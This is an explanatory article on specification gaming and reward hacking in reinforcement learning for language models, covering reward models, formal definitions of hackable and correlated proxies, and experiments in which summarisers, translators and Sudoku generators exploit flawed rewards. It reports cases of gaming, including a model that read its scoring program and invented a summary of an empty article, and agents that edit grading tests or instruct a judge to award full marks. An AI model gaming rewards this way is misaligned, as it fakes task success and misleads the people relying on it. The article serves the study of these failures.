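# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning for text generation: how rewards meant to capture intent are exploited

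## How is a text generator trained on a reward that stands for intent?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving the objective's purpose. It can occur wherever a machine optimises a number, and it became a practical problem for language models because of how developers finish training them. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives a score for each one (the reward) and shifts towards whatever scored well. With text, the score often has to stand for whether an answer did what somebody wanted, which no program can compute.

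### Generation as a sequence of choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of options at each step between 32,000 and 128,000. Adding the chosen token to the text produces the next state, and the process repeats until the model picks a special token that ends the response.

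The rule for picking tokens is the policy. Here the policy simply is the text generator under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets the reward to zero at every step except the last, where the finished response receives its score $R(x, y)$. Training aims to maximize the expected value of that score over the prompts. A response of perhaps five hundred tokens therefore gets a single number, which doesn't show which sentences contributed to it.

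Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts reinforcement learning for text generation with the textbook case of a thermostat, which starts by switching the heater at random and collects a reward at each step as the room warms and cools. A text policy can already write competently when this training begins, and its response does not affect which prompt comes next. A complete episode consists of one prompt and one response.

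### The training loop

In each step, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response receives a score. Training then raises the probability of the responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, so after subtraction they carry weights of −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Each weight multiplies the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that response more likely. For $G$ responses sampled from the policy itself, with mean score $\bar{R}$, the update follows

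$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = R(x,y_i)-\bar{R}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Subtracting the mean makes the estimate less noisy without changing the direction it points in on average. If all four responses had scored the same, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. The reason for a high score appears nowhere in the formula. A response that earned 0.8 by being right and one that earned 0.8 by some quirk of the scorer get the same push.

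Three algorithms account for most of this literature:

- REINFORCE, from 1992, is the plain version: score times direction, averaged over samples.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from 2017, limits how much each update can gain by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1. It usually relies on a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from a partly written text.
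- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from 2024, drops the second network and compares each response with the mean of its group, as in the example above.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to score because a checker can compare them with a known solution or run the code. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, point out that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and do not directly encode helpfulness, safety or tone. The established method for scoring outputs on those qualities is a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements.

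The judgements are usually choices between two responses, since most people find it easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and his co-authors give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

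To turn many such choices into a score, developers assume a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden quality $r$, and the chance that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance of either being chosen is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers take a pretrained language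 model, remove its final layer, and attach one that outputs a single number.

The South African example also shows why the learned reward is a proxy. The preferred answer was more accurate, longer and more cautious than the other, and the recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led to it. A reward model can fit thousands of such pairs well by learning some mixture of accuracy, length and caution. People's preferences also differ, but the basic formula assumes that everyone shares one hidden scale. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the true utility of a response, which nobody observes, from the learned reward, which training maximises. These are usually called the true reward (how good an output is by the designer's purpose) and the proxy reward (the computable score used in its place).

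Replacing the reward model with a judge model, a language model prompted to grade outputs, does not remove the gap between reward and intent. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates interactive educational web pages, with a judge that also sees how the page looks. The judge's reward averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings of the same sample averaged 0.25. A uniform offset would be harmless because training subtracts the mean, but the judge still has to rank the pages in the same order as a human would and give them clearly different scores. An earlier version of the prompt did not define what an ordinary or a good page looks like, and its scores clustered near the top of the scale, which left very little difference between pages for training to use.

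### The objective with a leash

Developers rarely maximise the proxy reward alone. They also keep the policy near a reference model, which is normally the model from which this stage of training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved, in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits).

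OpenAI's InstructGPT made the full recipe standard in 2022. Its developers fine-tuned a model on example answers, fitted a reward model on about 33,000 prompts, and ran PPO on about 31,000. For each reward-model prompt, people ranked between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Later recipes have many more stages. Lambert reports that the last stage for DeepSeek-R1 mixed checkable reasoning problems with general preference rewards, and developers of several 2026 models first train specialists and then merge their skills into one model. The learned preference score is still used, but as one component among several.

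### Kinds of intent-based reward term

An intent-based reward term is any part of the proxy reward that estimates whether a text does what the user or designer wanted. The preference model just described is the broadest kind. It has to learn what people wanted from the choices alone, because it is never given a statement of it.

A narrower kind of reward comes from a classifier for one property. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) addresses summaries that contradict or add to their source. It uses an existing classifier that outputs "1" if one text follows from another and "0" if it doesn't. The classifier is given the source document and the summary, and the log-probability of "1" is the reward. Faithfulness is only part of what a reader wants from a summary, since a summary that copies one unimportant sentence is perfectly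 faithful.

These classifiers need training data for each property, while a judge model needs only a prompt, and developers have since moved much of the scoring to judges. In *GTAlign* (2025), the judge receives the query, an ideal answer, the assistant's response and a written statement of the user's intent, which the assistant never sees. It returns a score from 0 to 4. If the query is ambiguous, the instructions count a thoughtful clarifying question as aligned with the intent. This is about as direct as an intent reward gets, but somebody has to write the intent down first, and the score can be no better than that description.

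A rubric breaks the description into weighted criteria. *SPARD* (2026) gives the judge a list of criteria and instructs it to weight them and give an overall score from 0 to 5, with reasons that cite passages of the response. The prompt also instructs the judge to be strict and to ignore format and length, presumably because judges often fail to.

### Whose intent?

"Intent" means three different things in this work, and a reward for one can be useless or harmful when used for another.

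A user's intent is what they wanted from a request, including what they left unstated. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that score computer-operating agents, scores intent alignment separately from task success. An agent that completes its task but deletes mail it was only asked to read gets 0 for intent alignment. An agent that accidentally clicks an advertisement gets 0.5 if the click has no effect remaining at the end of the run. Of 440 successful runs, 380 received full marks for intent alignment.

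The designer's intent is what the designer wants the system to bring about, and the user may not share that intent or even know about it. For example, a company might want its chatbot to keep customers talking, and a reward that captures this aim exactly can still work against the customer.

The third meaning is the intention an agent states for its own action. In *IntentScore*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a scorer around this meaning for an agent that operates a desktop computer. At each step, the agent proposes up to three actions and writes a short rationale for each. The scorer converts the current screen, the task and the recent steps into one vector, and the proposed action and its rationale into another. The score is the similarity of the two vectors. The researchers trained the scorer on about 399,000 recorded steps, many labeled as correct or incorrect.

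In the hardest offline test, the scorer had to tell the correct action from one belonging to a neighbouring step of the same task. Adding the rationale raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 94.9%, and training on more operating systems raised it to 97.5%. In one recorded task, the agent had to return to another open document. The scorer gave 0.401 to the agent's default proposal, the Alt+Tab shortcut, whose destination depends on the order of the windows. It gave 0.637 to a proposal to use the program's Window menu, with a rationale that explained the choice. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer tasks, letting the scorer pick among the proposals raised the success rate from 45.2% to 52.1%, while picking at random gave 44.2%.

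But part of the input to this score is a rationale that the agent itself wrote, which need not describe what produced the click. A policy trained on the score could raise it either by proposing a better action or by attaching to the same action a rationale that resembles those of correct actions. Chen and colleagues only re-ranked proposals, with an average of 2.19 distinct ones to choose from, and did not train an agent on the score, so the agent had no opportunity to learn which rationales score well. They did check whether the phrasing of an action affects the score. An earlier classifier of theirs reached 0.999 on their measure of sensitivity to style, which means that its score depended almost entirely on wording. The later design reduced this figure to 0.031. That is a large improvement for ordinary differences in phrasing, but it does not show how the score would respond to wording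 that training had shaped to raise it.

### A chatbot with two rewards

Most real rewards add several terms together. *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes* (Su, Jhan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early chatbot trained to steer its conversation partner. The designer chose whether the partner should talk at greater length, express a particular emotion, or use words from a particular group, such as food. During training, existing chatbots played the partner. The chatbot read an opening line $x$ and replied, and the partner answered. One term of the reward, the intention reward $R_I$, measured the partner's answer, for example by counting its words.

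Nothing in $R_I$ refers to the opening line. A reply that ignores $x$ completely costs nothing if it draws the right answer from the partner. The researchers therefore added a coherence reward $R_C$, the probability that a separate language model would have given the same reply to the same opening line, and trained on the weighted sum

$$R = \lambda R_I + (1-\lambda) R_C$$

Training without $R_C$ made the chatbot's replies nearly identical to one another and irrelevant to the conversation. Their similarity score rose from 0.62 before training to about 0.99, where 1 means that the replies repeat each other. Conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a reply is given the opening line, rose from about 50 to over 10,000.

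With both terms in place, perplexity for the food intention ranged from about 64 to 246, depending on which partners the chatbot had trained with. That is a huge repair, yet human readers were still unhappy. Nineteen people answered the chatbot's replies and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant those replies were to the opening line. These are the results for the version that had trained with three different partners:

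| Intention | Effect on people's answers, before → after training | Relevance of the chatbot's replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers (words) | 5.82 → 7.21 | 3.10 → 2.79 |
| Anxiety (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.41 → 0.39 | 3.10 → 3.21 |
| Food words (frequency) | 0.05 → 0.68 | 3.10 → 1.53 |

The food chatbot usually ended up asking "What is your favorite food?" regardless of the opening line, and people do reply to that question with food words. The anxiety chatbot lost no relevance, although its effect on people was tiny, so influencing people and staying relevant need not conflict strongly. With only nineteen raters, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the fall from 3.10 to 1.53 is unlikely to be.

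The coherence term was itself a proxy, based on how likely another model estimated a reply to be. Because the reward was a weighted sum, a large enough gain in food words could offset a loss of coherence, at a rate set by λ.

Current systems have better scorers but still add the scores together. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant that offers help before the user asks. Its reward starts with fixed rules for the format and timing of an offer. A judge then scores the offer from 1 to 5 on whether it matches the user's recorded need, whether it is plausible in context, and whether it is useful at all. The reward adds these three scores, each with its own weight. If the weights are equal, an offer that scores 5 for plausibility and 2 for matching the need earns as much as one with those two scores reversed.

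## What counts as gaming a reward?

A chatbot that asks everyone about their favourite food earns a high score but makes poor conversation. This could be called gaming, a badly chosen reward or a simple mistake, depending on which of researchers' conflicting definitions is used.

### The boat race

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course but earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximize that score. Its developers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

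The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute such behaviour to how designers specify the task. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. They also concede that there is no objective way to separate gaming from a welcome solution that nobody had thought of, so telling them apart requires knowing what the designer wanted.

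A system can game a reward without meaning to cheat. The training update does not depend on why a response scored well, so a policy can learn to game its reward without representing the reward at all. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, therefore require only that the action scores highly and that the developers or users did not intend it. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but the file for one was empty. The model read the scoring program, which checked only the format, and then made up a summary of the missing article. This looks much more deliberate than a boat going in circles, but both meet the two conditions.

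### Tampering, overoptimisation and ordinary error

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two forms. An agent can influence the reward function, for instance by altering the scoring program or the human feedback that trains it, or it can influence the information the function receives. In gaming, by contrast, the process runs as built but gives a high score to output its designers did not want. Many researchers use "reward hacking" for both. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, avoid that term because they want to discuss only text that a learned reward scores too highly.

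A text generator that can only return an answer has little to tamper with, while one that can run programs may be able to edit the tests that grade its code. Some cases fall in between, such as a response that tells the judge model to award full marks. It changes no program but interferes with how the judge applies its criteria. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if it took the effects into account. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a related distinction based on what designers have to fix, which is the score if it favours the wrong behaviour and the environment if a bug lets an agent bypass the task. This boundary is fuzzy too, according to the survey, because the score and the environment together make up the task.

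In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising as training continues, while the gold reward, a stronger score withheld from training, starts to fall. Researchers can measure this pattern without identifying a particular trick, and the fall may come from many small changes in the text. Conversely, a reader can recognise gaming in a single response without seeing how the rewards changed during training.

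Researchers often explain both through Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the usual version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This is a sound warning, but it doesn't specify what makes a measure good or how much worse it has to get before it stops being good.

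A mistake becomes gaming when it raises the score and training makes it more common. Ordinary errors can occur without a target or optimisation pressure. A summariser may get a date wrong and a reward model may miss it, but if wrong dates earn no more than right ones, nothing in training makes them more common. Pang and colleagues use the term in a similar way, for undesirable patterns that appear in the text as training converges on high rewards. The two conditions of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues seem too broad because, taken literally, they cover a single wrong date in a summary that happens to score well.

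### Unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the reward function $R$. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{R_1}(\pi) < J_{R_1}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R_2}(\pi) > J_{R_2}(\pi')$$

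A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms, but the same arithmetic applies to summaries. Suppose a summary can be accurate, complete and readable, and the true reward gives one point for each. A proxy that gives one point each for accuracy and completeness, and ignores readability, is unhackable as long as each quality is either present or absent. A summary that scores higher on this proxy has at least one more of the two rewarded qualities, and the other summary's readability can at most cancel that lead. A proxy that rewards only accuracy is hackable. It scores an accurate summary that is incomplete and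 unreadable (true reward 1) above a complete and readable one with an error (true reward 2).

The safe proxy stops being safe once policies involve chance, as they do in text generation. Suppose one policy writes summaries that are always readable but never accurate or complete, so its true reward is 1 and its proxy reward is 0. A second policy writes summaries that are accurate half the time but never readable or complete, so it earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

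Even a proxy that puts every single output in the right order can fail. Suppose the three possible answers to a prompt deserve 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy gives them 1, 0.9 and 0:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the middling answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gives the best answer 70% of the time, the worst 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The proxy scores the first policy higher, although the second is better. To rule out every such reversal, a proxy has to rank answers correctly and also get the relative sizes of the differences between their rewards right. For single responses to prompts, the only proxies that do this are the true reward multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant for each prompt.

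The general theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, which roughly means a set with some volume. On such a set, two reward functions that are unhackable and not constant must rank all the policies identically. A constant reward is also unhackable, but a policy can't learn anything from it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by comparing the direction of change that raises the true reward fastest at a given policy with the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Unless the two directions are identical, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. If they are identical at every policy, the rewards agree on every comparison, and the proxy is no simpler a description of what people want than the true reward.

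The theorem still applies to the set of near-optimal policies and to the set of policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. It also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model, because a text generator gives every token some probability and can shift those probabilities slightly in any direction. A tight KL limit may prevent a large loss, but it does not make the proxy unhackable.

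For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. Two policies always lie on one line, and any two rewards that are non-constant over them rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. With three policies that are not on one line, a proxy can rate the best two equally and the third lower, which drops one of the true reward's preferences without reversing any.

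A training run passes through finitely many versions of a policy, so the finite case has some practical interest. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. Constructing one would require knowing the true reward and which policies training will produce.

The negative result also has limits. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The definition also counts an excellent policy with a low proxy score against a proxy as much as a terrible policy with a high one, though training that maximises the proxy is likely to produce only the second. A reversal counts however small it is. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs whose true rewards differ by less than some tolerance, which would bring the definition closer to what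 a developer worries about.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the way designers choose a reward in practice. Designers have some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and pick a score that tracks quality within it. The formal version of this range is a *base policy*, which for a text generator is normally the reference model. Take outputs that the base policy writes, and score each with the true reward $R$ and the candidate proxy $\tilde R$. The candidate is a correlated proxy if

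$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(x,y)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(x,y)-J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R}\right]=\rho>0$$

where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, taken over the base policy's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ ends up with less true reward than the base policy had:

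$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The definition is a precise form of Goodhart's law. Before optimisation, the proxy is a good measure in the sense that it correlates with quality on the base policy's outputs. It may be very wrong about outputs that the base policy never produces, and optimisation moves the policy towards such outputs. A reward model trained on the base policy's responses usually meets the correlation condition if it predicts well on new responses of the same kind.

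Both conditions are necessary. If any reward could count as a proxy, then maximising a score unrelated to quality would count as hacking whenever the text got worse, even though no one had reason to trust that score. Almost every proxy leaves a policy short of the best possible result, so without a threshold for the true reward, every disappointing improvement would also count as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold at the base policy's true reward because a developer whose trained model falls below it would have done better to skip the training.

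Their language-model experiment illustrates the definition. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller, less robust one served as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the large model. After training on the small model without any restraint, the median score on the large one over five runs was 9.16. The "true" reward was also a proxy, though one that was harder to hack. The researchers found that enough optimisation could hack the large model too, so they did not train a policy on it for comparison.

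Later papers build on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it and calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to derive a lower bound on the true reward of policies that stay near the base policy.

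### Four cases

The definitions differ in what they apply to. Skalse and colleagues classify a pair of rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues judge the policy that results from training, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues judge a single action.

| Case | Are the two rewards hackable? (Skalse) | Has hacking occurred? (Laidlaw) | Is the output gaming? (Nishimura-Gasparian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy is the negative of the true reward | Yes | No | Yes |
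| The policy becomes mediocre but stays above the base | Yes | No | Depends on the output |
| Near-empty summary, technically faithful | Depends on the true reward | Depends on the true reward | Yes, if nobody wanted it |
| Better replies on average, with a new fault | Yes, if the proxy favours the fault | No | Yes, for the faulty replies |

**A negated reward.** Suppose a programming error reverses the sign of the score, so training drives quality down as far as it can. The intended and negated rewards are plainly hackable, but their correlation is −1, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the negated reward as a proxy, and therefore would not call this hacking. Their definition matches intuition here, since this is a broken reward that a glance at a few scores would expose.

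The correlation test can miss a very similar fault because it pools all prompts. Take an easy prompt whose two answers deserve 0.8 and 0.9, and a hard one whose answers deserve 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a proxy gives the easy pair 0.9 and 0.8, and the hard pair 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation over the four answers is 0.96, because the proxy correctly gives higher scores on the easy prompt. But training usually compares answers to the same prompt, and this proxy scores the worse answer higher on both prompts. It steers training just as a negated reward would, yet it passes the test. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would catch this.

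Suppose the base policy has a true reward of 0.5. During training, the true reward rises to 0.7 and then slips to 0.6, while the proxy climbs throughout. This is overoptimisation, and the versions at 0.7 and 0.6 are the kind of pair that makes two rewards hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking, because 0.6 is still above 0.5 and they deliberately exclude results that are mediocre without being obviously bad. A developer might disagree, since the version at 0.7 was better. If the developer had taken that version as the base policy, the same final model would count as hacked, provided that the proxy and true reward were also correlated under that policy.

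Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to this dependence on a freely chosen base policy. A policy can fall below a very good base policy without harming anyone, and a single threshold doesn't distinguish a policy just below it from one far below it. They find the older definition no more informative about harm, since two rewards can be hackable whether the trained policy is good or bad. They instead compare against what would happen if nobody deployed the system. For a text generator, that would mean comparing its answer with no answer.

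When Pang and colleagues trained a summariser on a classifier's estimate of faithfulness, more than 90% of its summaries shrank to two tokens or fewer. They grant that the source can "technically" entail such a summary, so the classifier may well have been right about faithfulness. The policy has succeeded if faithfulness is the true reward, but if the true reward is usefulness to a reader, the policy has almost entirely failed and the rewards are hackable. To count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, faithful summaries must also have tended to be more useful before training, which is plausible. Both formal definitions take the true reward as given, so they cannot settle a disagreement about what it should have been. The right choice is fairly obvious here, because people who ask for a summary want to learn something from it, but it would be much less obvious for an answer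 so cautious that it is unhelpful.

Training can raise the average true reward while introducing a new fault. Suppose every reply has a true reward of 0.5 before training. Afterwards, 90% of replies have a true reward of 0.7, and the other 10% cite invented sources and have a true reward of 0.1. The average has risen to 0.64, so no hacking has occurred by Laidlaw and colleagues' test. But if the proxy gives extra credit for the invented sources, each of those replies is unintended and scores highly. A version of the policy without them would have a higher true reward and a lower proxy reward, which makes the two rewards hackable.

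This is probably the most common of the four cases in released models, since developers have little reason to release a model that has become worse overall. It is also the case where the base-policy threshold is least useful to them. If the replies with invented sources were as good as the rest, the average would be 0.70, so the proxy still lowers the average by 0.06 even though training has improved the model overall.

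## How does a rare error in the reward become common behaviour?

A careful developer would probably notice if a tenth of all replies contained invented sources. But training can also start from a fault so rare that it barely affects the reward model's measured accuracy, and make that fault common within a few dozen updates.

Developers usually check a reward model on human judgements held out from its training set, so the measured accuracy is an average over texts collected beforehand. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, and the policy keeps shifting towards whatever scores well. A bad reply that the reward model overrates therefore becomes more common, and the reward model repeats the mistake more and more often, whereas a good reply that it underrates becomes rarer and the developer misses out on it.

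### One reply in a thousand

A hypothetical company trains a model to write customer-support replies. The reward is a classifier's estimate of whether the reply met the customer's request. At the start of training, one reply in 1,000 falsely says that the problem is solved. The classifier gives this reply 0.95, because it reads like the end of a successful conversation, and gives every other reply 0.60. If the other replies deserve 0.60 and the false one deserves 0, the classifier scores 99.9% of replies correctly.

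In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the probability of every reply by $e$ raised to the power of its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $p_t$ is the share of false replies after $t$ updates, then

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 0.35\,t$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the false reply. It starts at about −6.9 and reaches 0 when half of all replies are false. Each update adds the score gap of 0.35, so reaching 0 takes about 20 updates.

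| Updates | False replies | Average score | Average true reward | Replies the classifier scores correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 96.8% |
| 15 | 16% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 20 | 52% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 48% |
| 30 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.02 | 3% |

The classifier never changes, and it would still score 99.9% on the original replies. Hardly anything looks wrong for the first ten updates. Making the error ten times rarer would delay the halfway point by fewer than seven updates, because the share grows almost exponentially while it is small. Under this formula the share keeps rising toward 100%, though a KL penalty would stop it sooner.

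Real training uses sampled replies, so the error spreads slowly at first. If the policy writes 16 replies to a prompt, the chance that at least one is false is initially 1.6%. With 64 replies, it is 6.2%. When none of the replies in a group is false, training on that group has no false reply to reinforce.

When a false reply does appear, training can reinforce it strongly. In a group of 16 with one false reply, subtracting the mean score gives that reply a weight of +0.33 and the others −0.02 each. GRPO in its usual form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the weights +3.9 and −0.26. These weights would be the same if the false reply had scored 0.61 instead of 0.95, because a smaller gap between its score and the others also reduces the standard deviation. They would be exactly the same only if the other 15 scores were equal. In practice those scores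 vary, and a very small advantage would be negligible compared with that variation.

### Three sources of error

Pang and colleagues gave an early demonstration in text. They traced undeserved high scores to three sources: wrong labels, patterns that happen to accompany good labels, and kinds of text missing from the labelled data. They used Sudoku to build an artificial case of each. A finished grid is written row by row as a text of 81 digits. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 digits and has to write the rest. A program can check whether the grid is valid, so the true reward is known, but training used only a classifier's estimate of validity.

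| Fault in the labelled data | Classifier's held-out accuracy | Valid grids during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of grids have the wrong label | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids share one pattern | 99.9% | about 7% (first 1,500 steps) |
| All grids end in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

The dataset held a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the dataset did. These wrong labels imitate annotators who consistently misjudge one rare kind of text. The classifier went on to accept all 1,000 new invalid grids of full length that ended in 7. The held-out test could not expose the problem because it was a random part of the same data. Any grid ending in 7 was mislabelled there too, so accepting it counted as correct.

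After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's outputs ended in 7, and the average reward was above 0.8. A generator trained only to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, 500 of them wrongly, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The bad labels did far less damage in that case because imitation training does not reward making a pattern more common than it is in the data. The loophole was quite narrow. The classifier rejected all 1,000 grids that ended in 7 but were too short, since its training data included shortened grids labelled invalid.

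**Accidental patterns.** In the second case every label was correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit among the last nine. A valid grid never does this, but avoiding it is only a small part of solving a Sudoku. During training, the average reward was 0.670 for outputs with a repeat, 0.983 for invalid outputs without one, and 0.999 for valid grids. Avoiding the repeat therefore raised the reward by about 0.31, and solving the rest of the puzzle added only another 0.016. Of the outputs without a repeat, 92.8% were invalid.

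The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English. Experts had marked up to five errors in each of a set of translations, and Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, presumably because an ellipsis rarely spoils a sentence. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only by imitation.

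In another run, the generator favoured the word "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the labelled tokens and was error-free about 95% of the time. It described countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission as countries that "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In yet another run, "in accordance with" became frequent. Since the favoured phrase changed from run to run, banning phrases one at a time looks hopeless. Pang and colleagues suspected that the generator would move on to other features, including some that are harder to recognise.

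**Missing kinds of text.** In the third Sudoku case, every labelled grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in another digit. The held-out grids also all ended in 1, so held-out accuracy did not measure how the classifier did on other endings.

The near-empty summaries described earlier have this cause. The task was to write one summary faithful to every article in a group, and the classifier that judged faithfulness was 79% accurate. The shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long, so its judgements of shorter ones were unpredictable.

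BLEURT, a more established metric trained to predict experts' ratings of translations, had a similar gap. Of the 247,157 translations in its training data, only 58 were highly repetitive, with repeats making up over 40% of their three-token sequences. Pang and colleagues used BLEURT to train a German-to-English translator. For sources longer than 180 tokens, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with under 20% repetition. Training raised the overall test score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of the long sources became more and more repetitive, including one that kept repeating "and then, you know".

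The models were small even by the standards of the time. The Sudoku generators had 43,000 parameters, the translators fewer than 100 million, and the summariser about 400 million. In the Sudoku experiments, Pang and colleagues generally chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest proxy reward, which makes gaming easier to show. They wanted to establish that gaming can happen with reasonable settings, and left open how easily it happens.

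### The same errors in newer reward models

Larger reward models still make errors of this kind. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and one written to game the score. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs that tested for the removal of hedges, one model did so only 21% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

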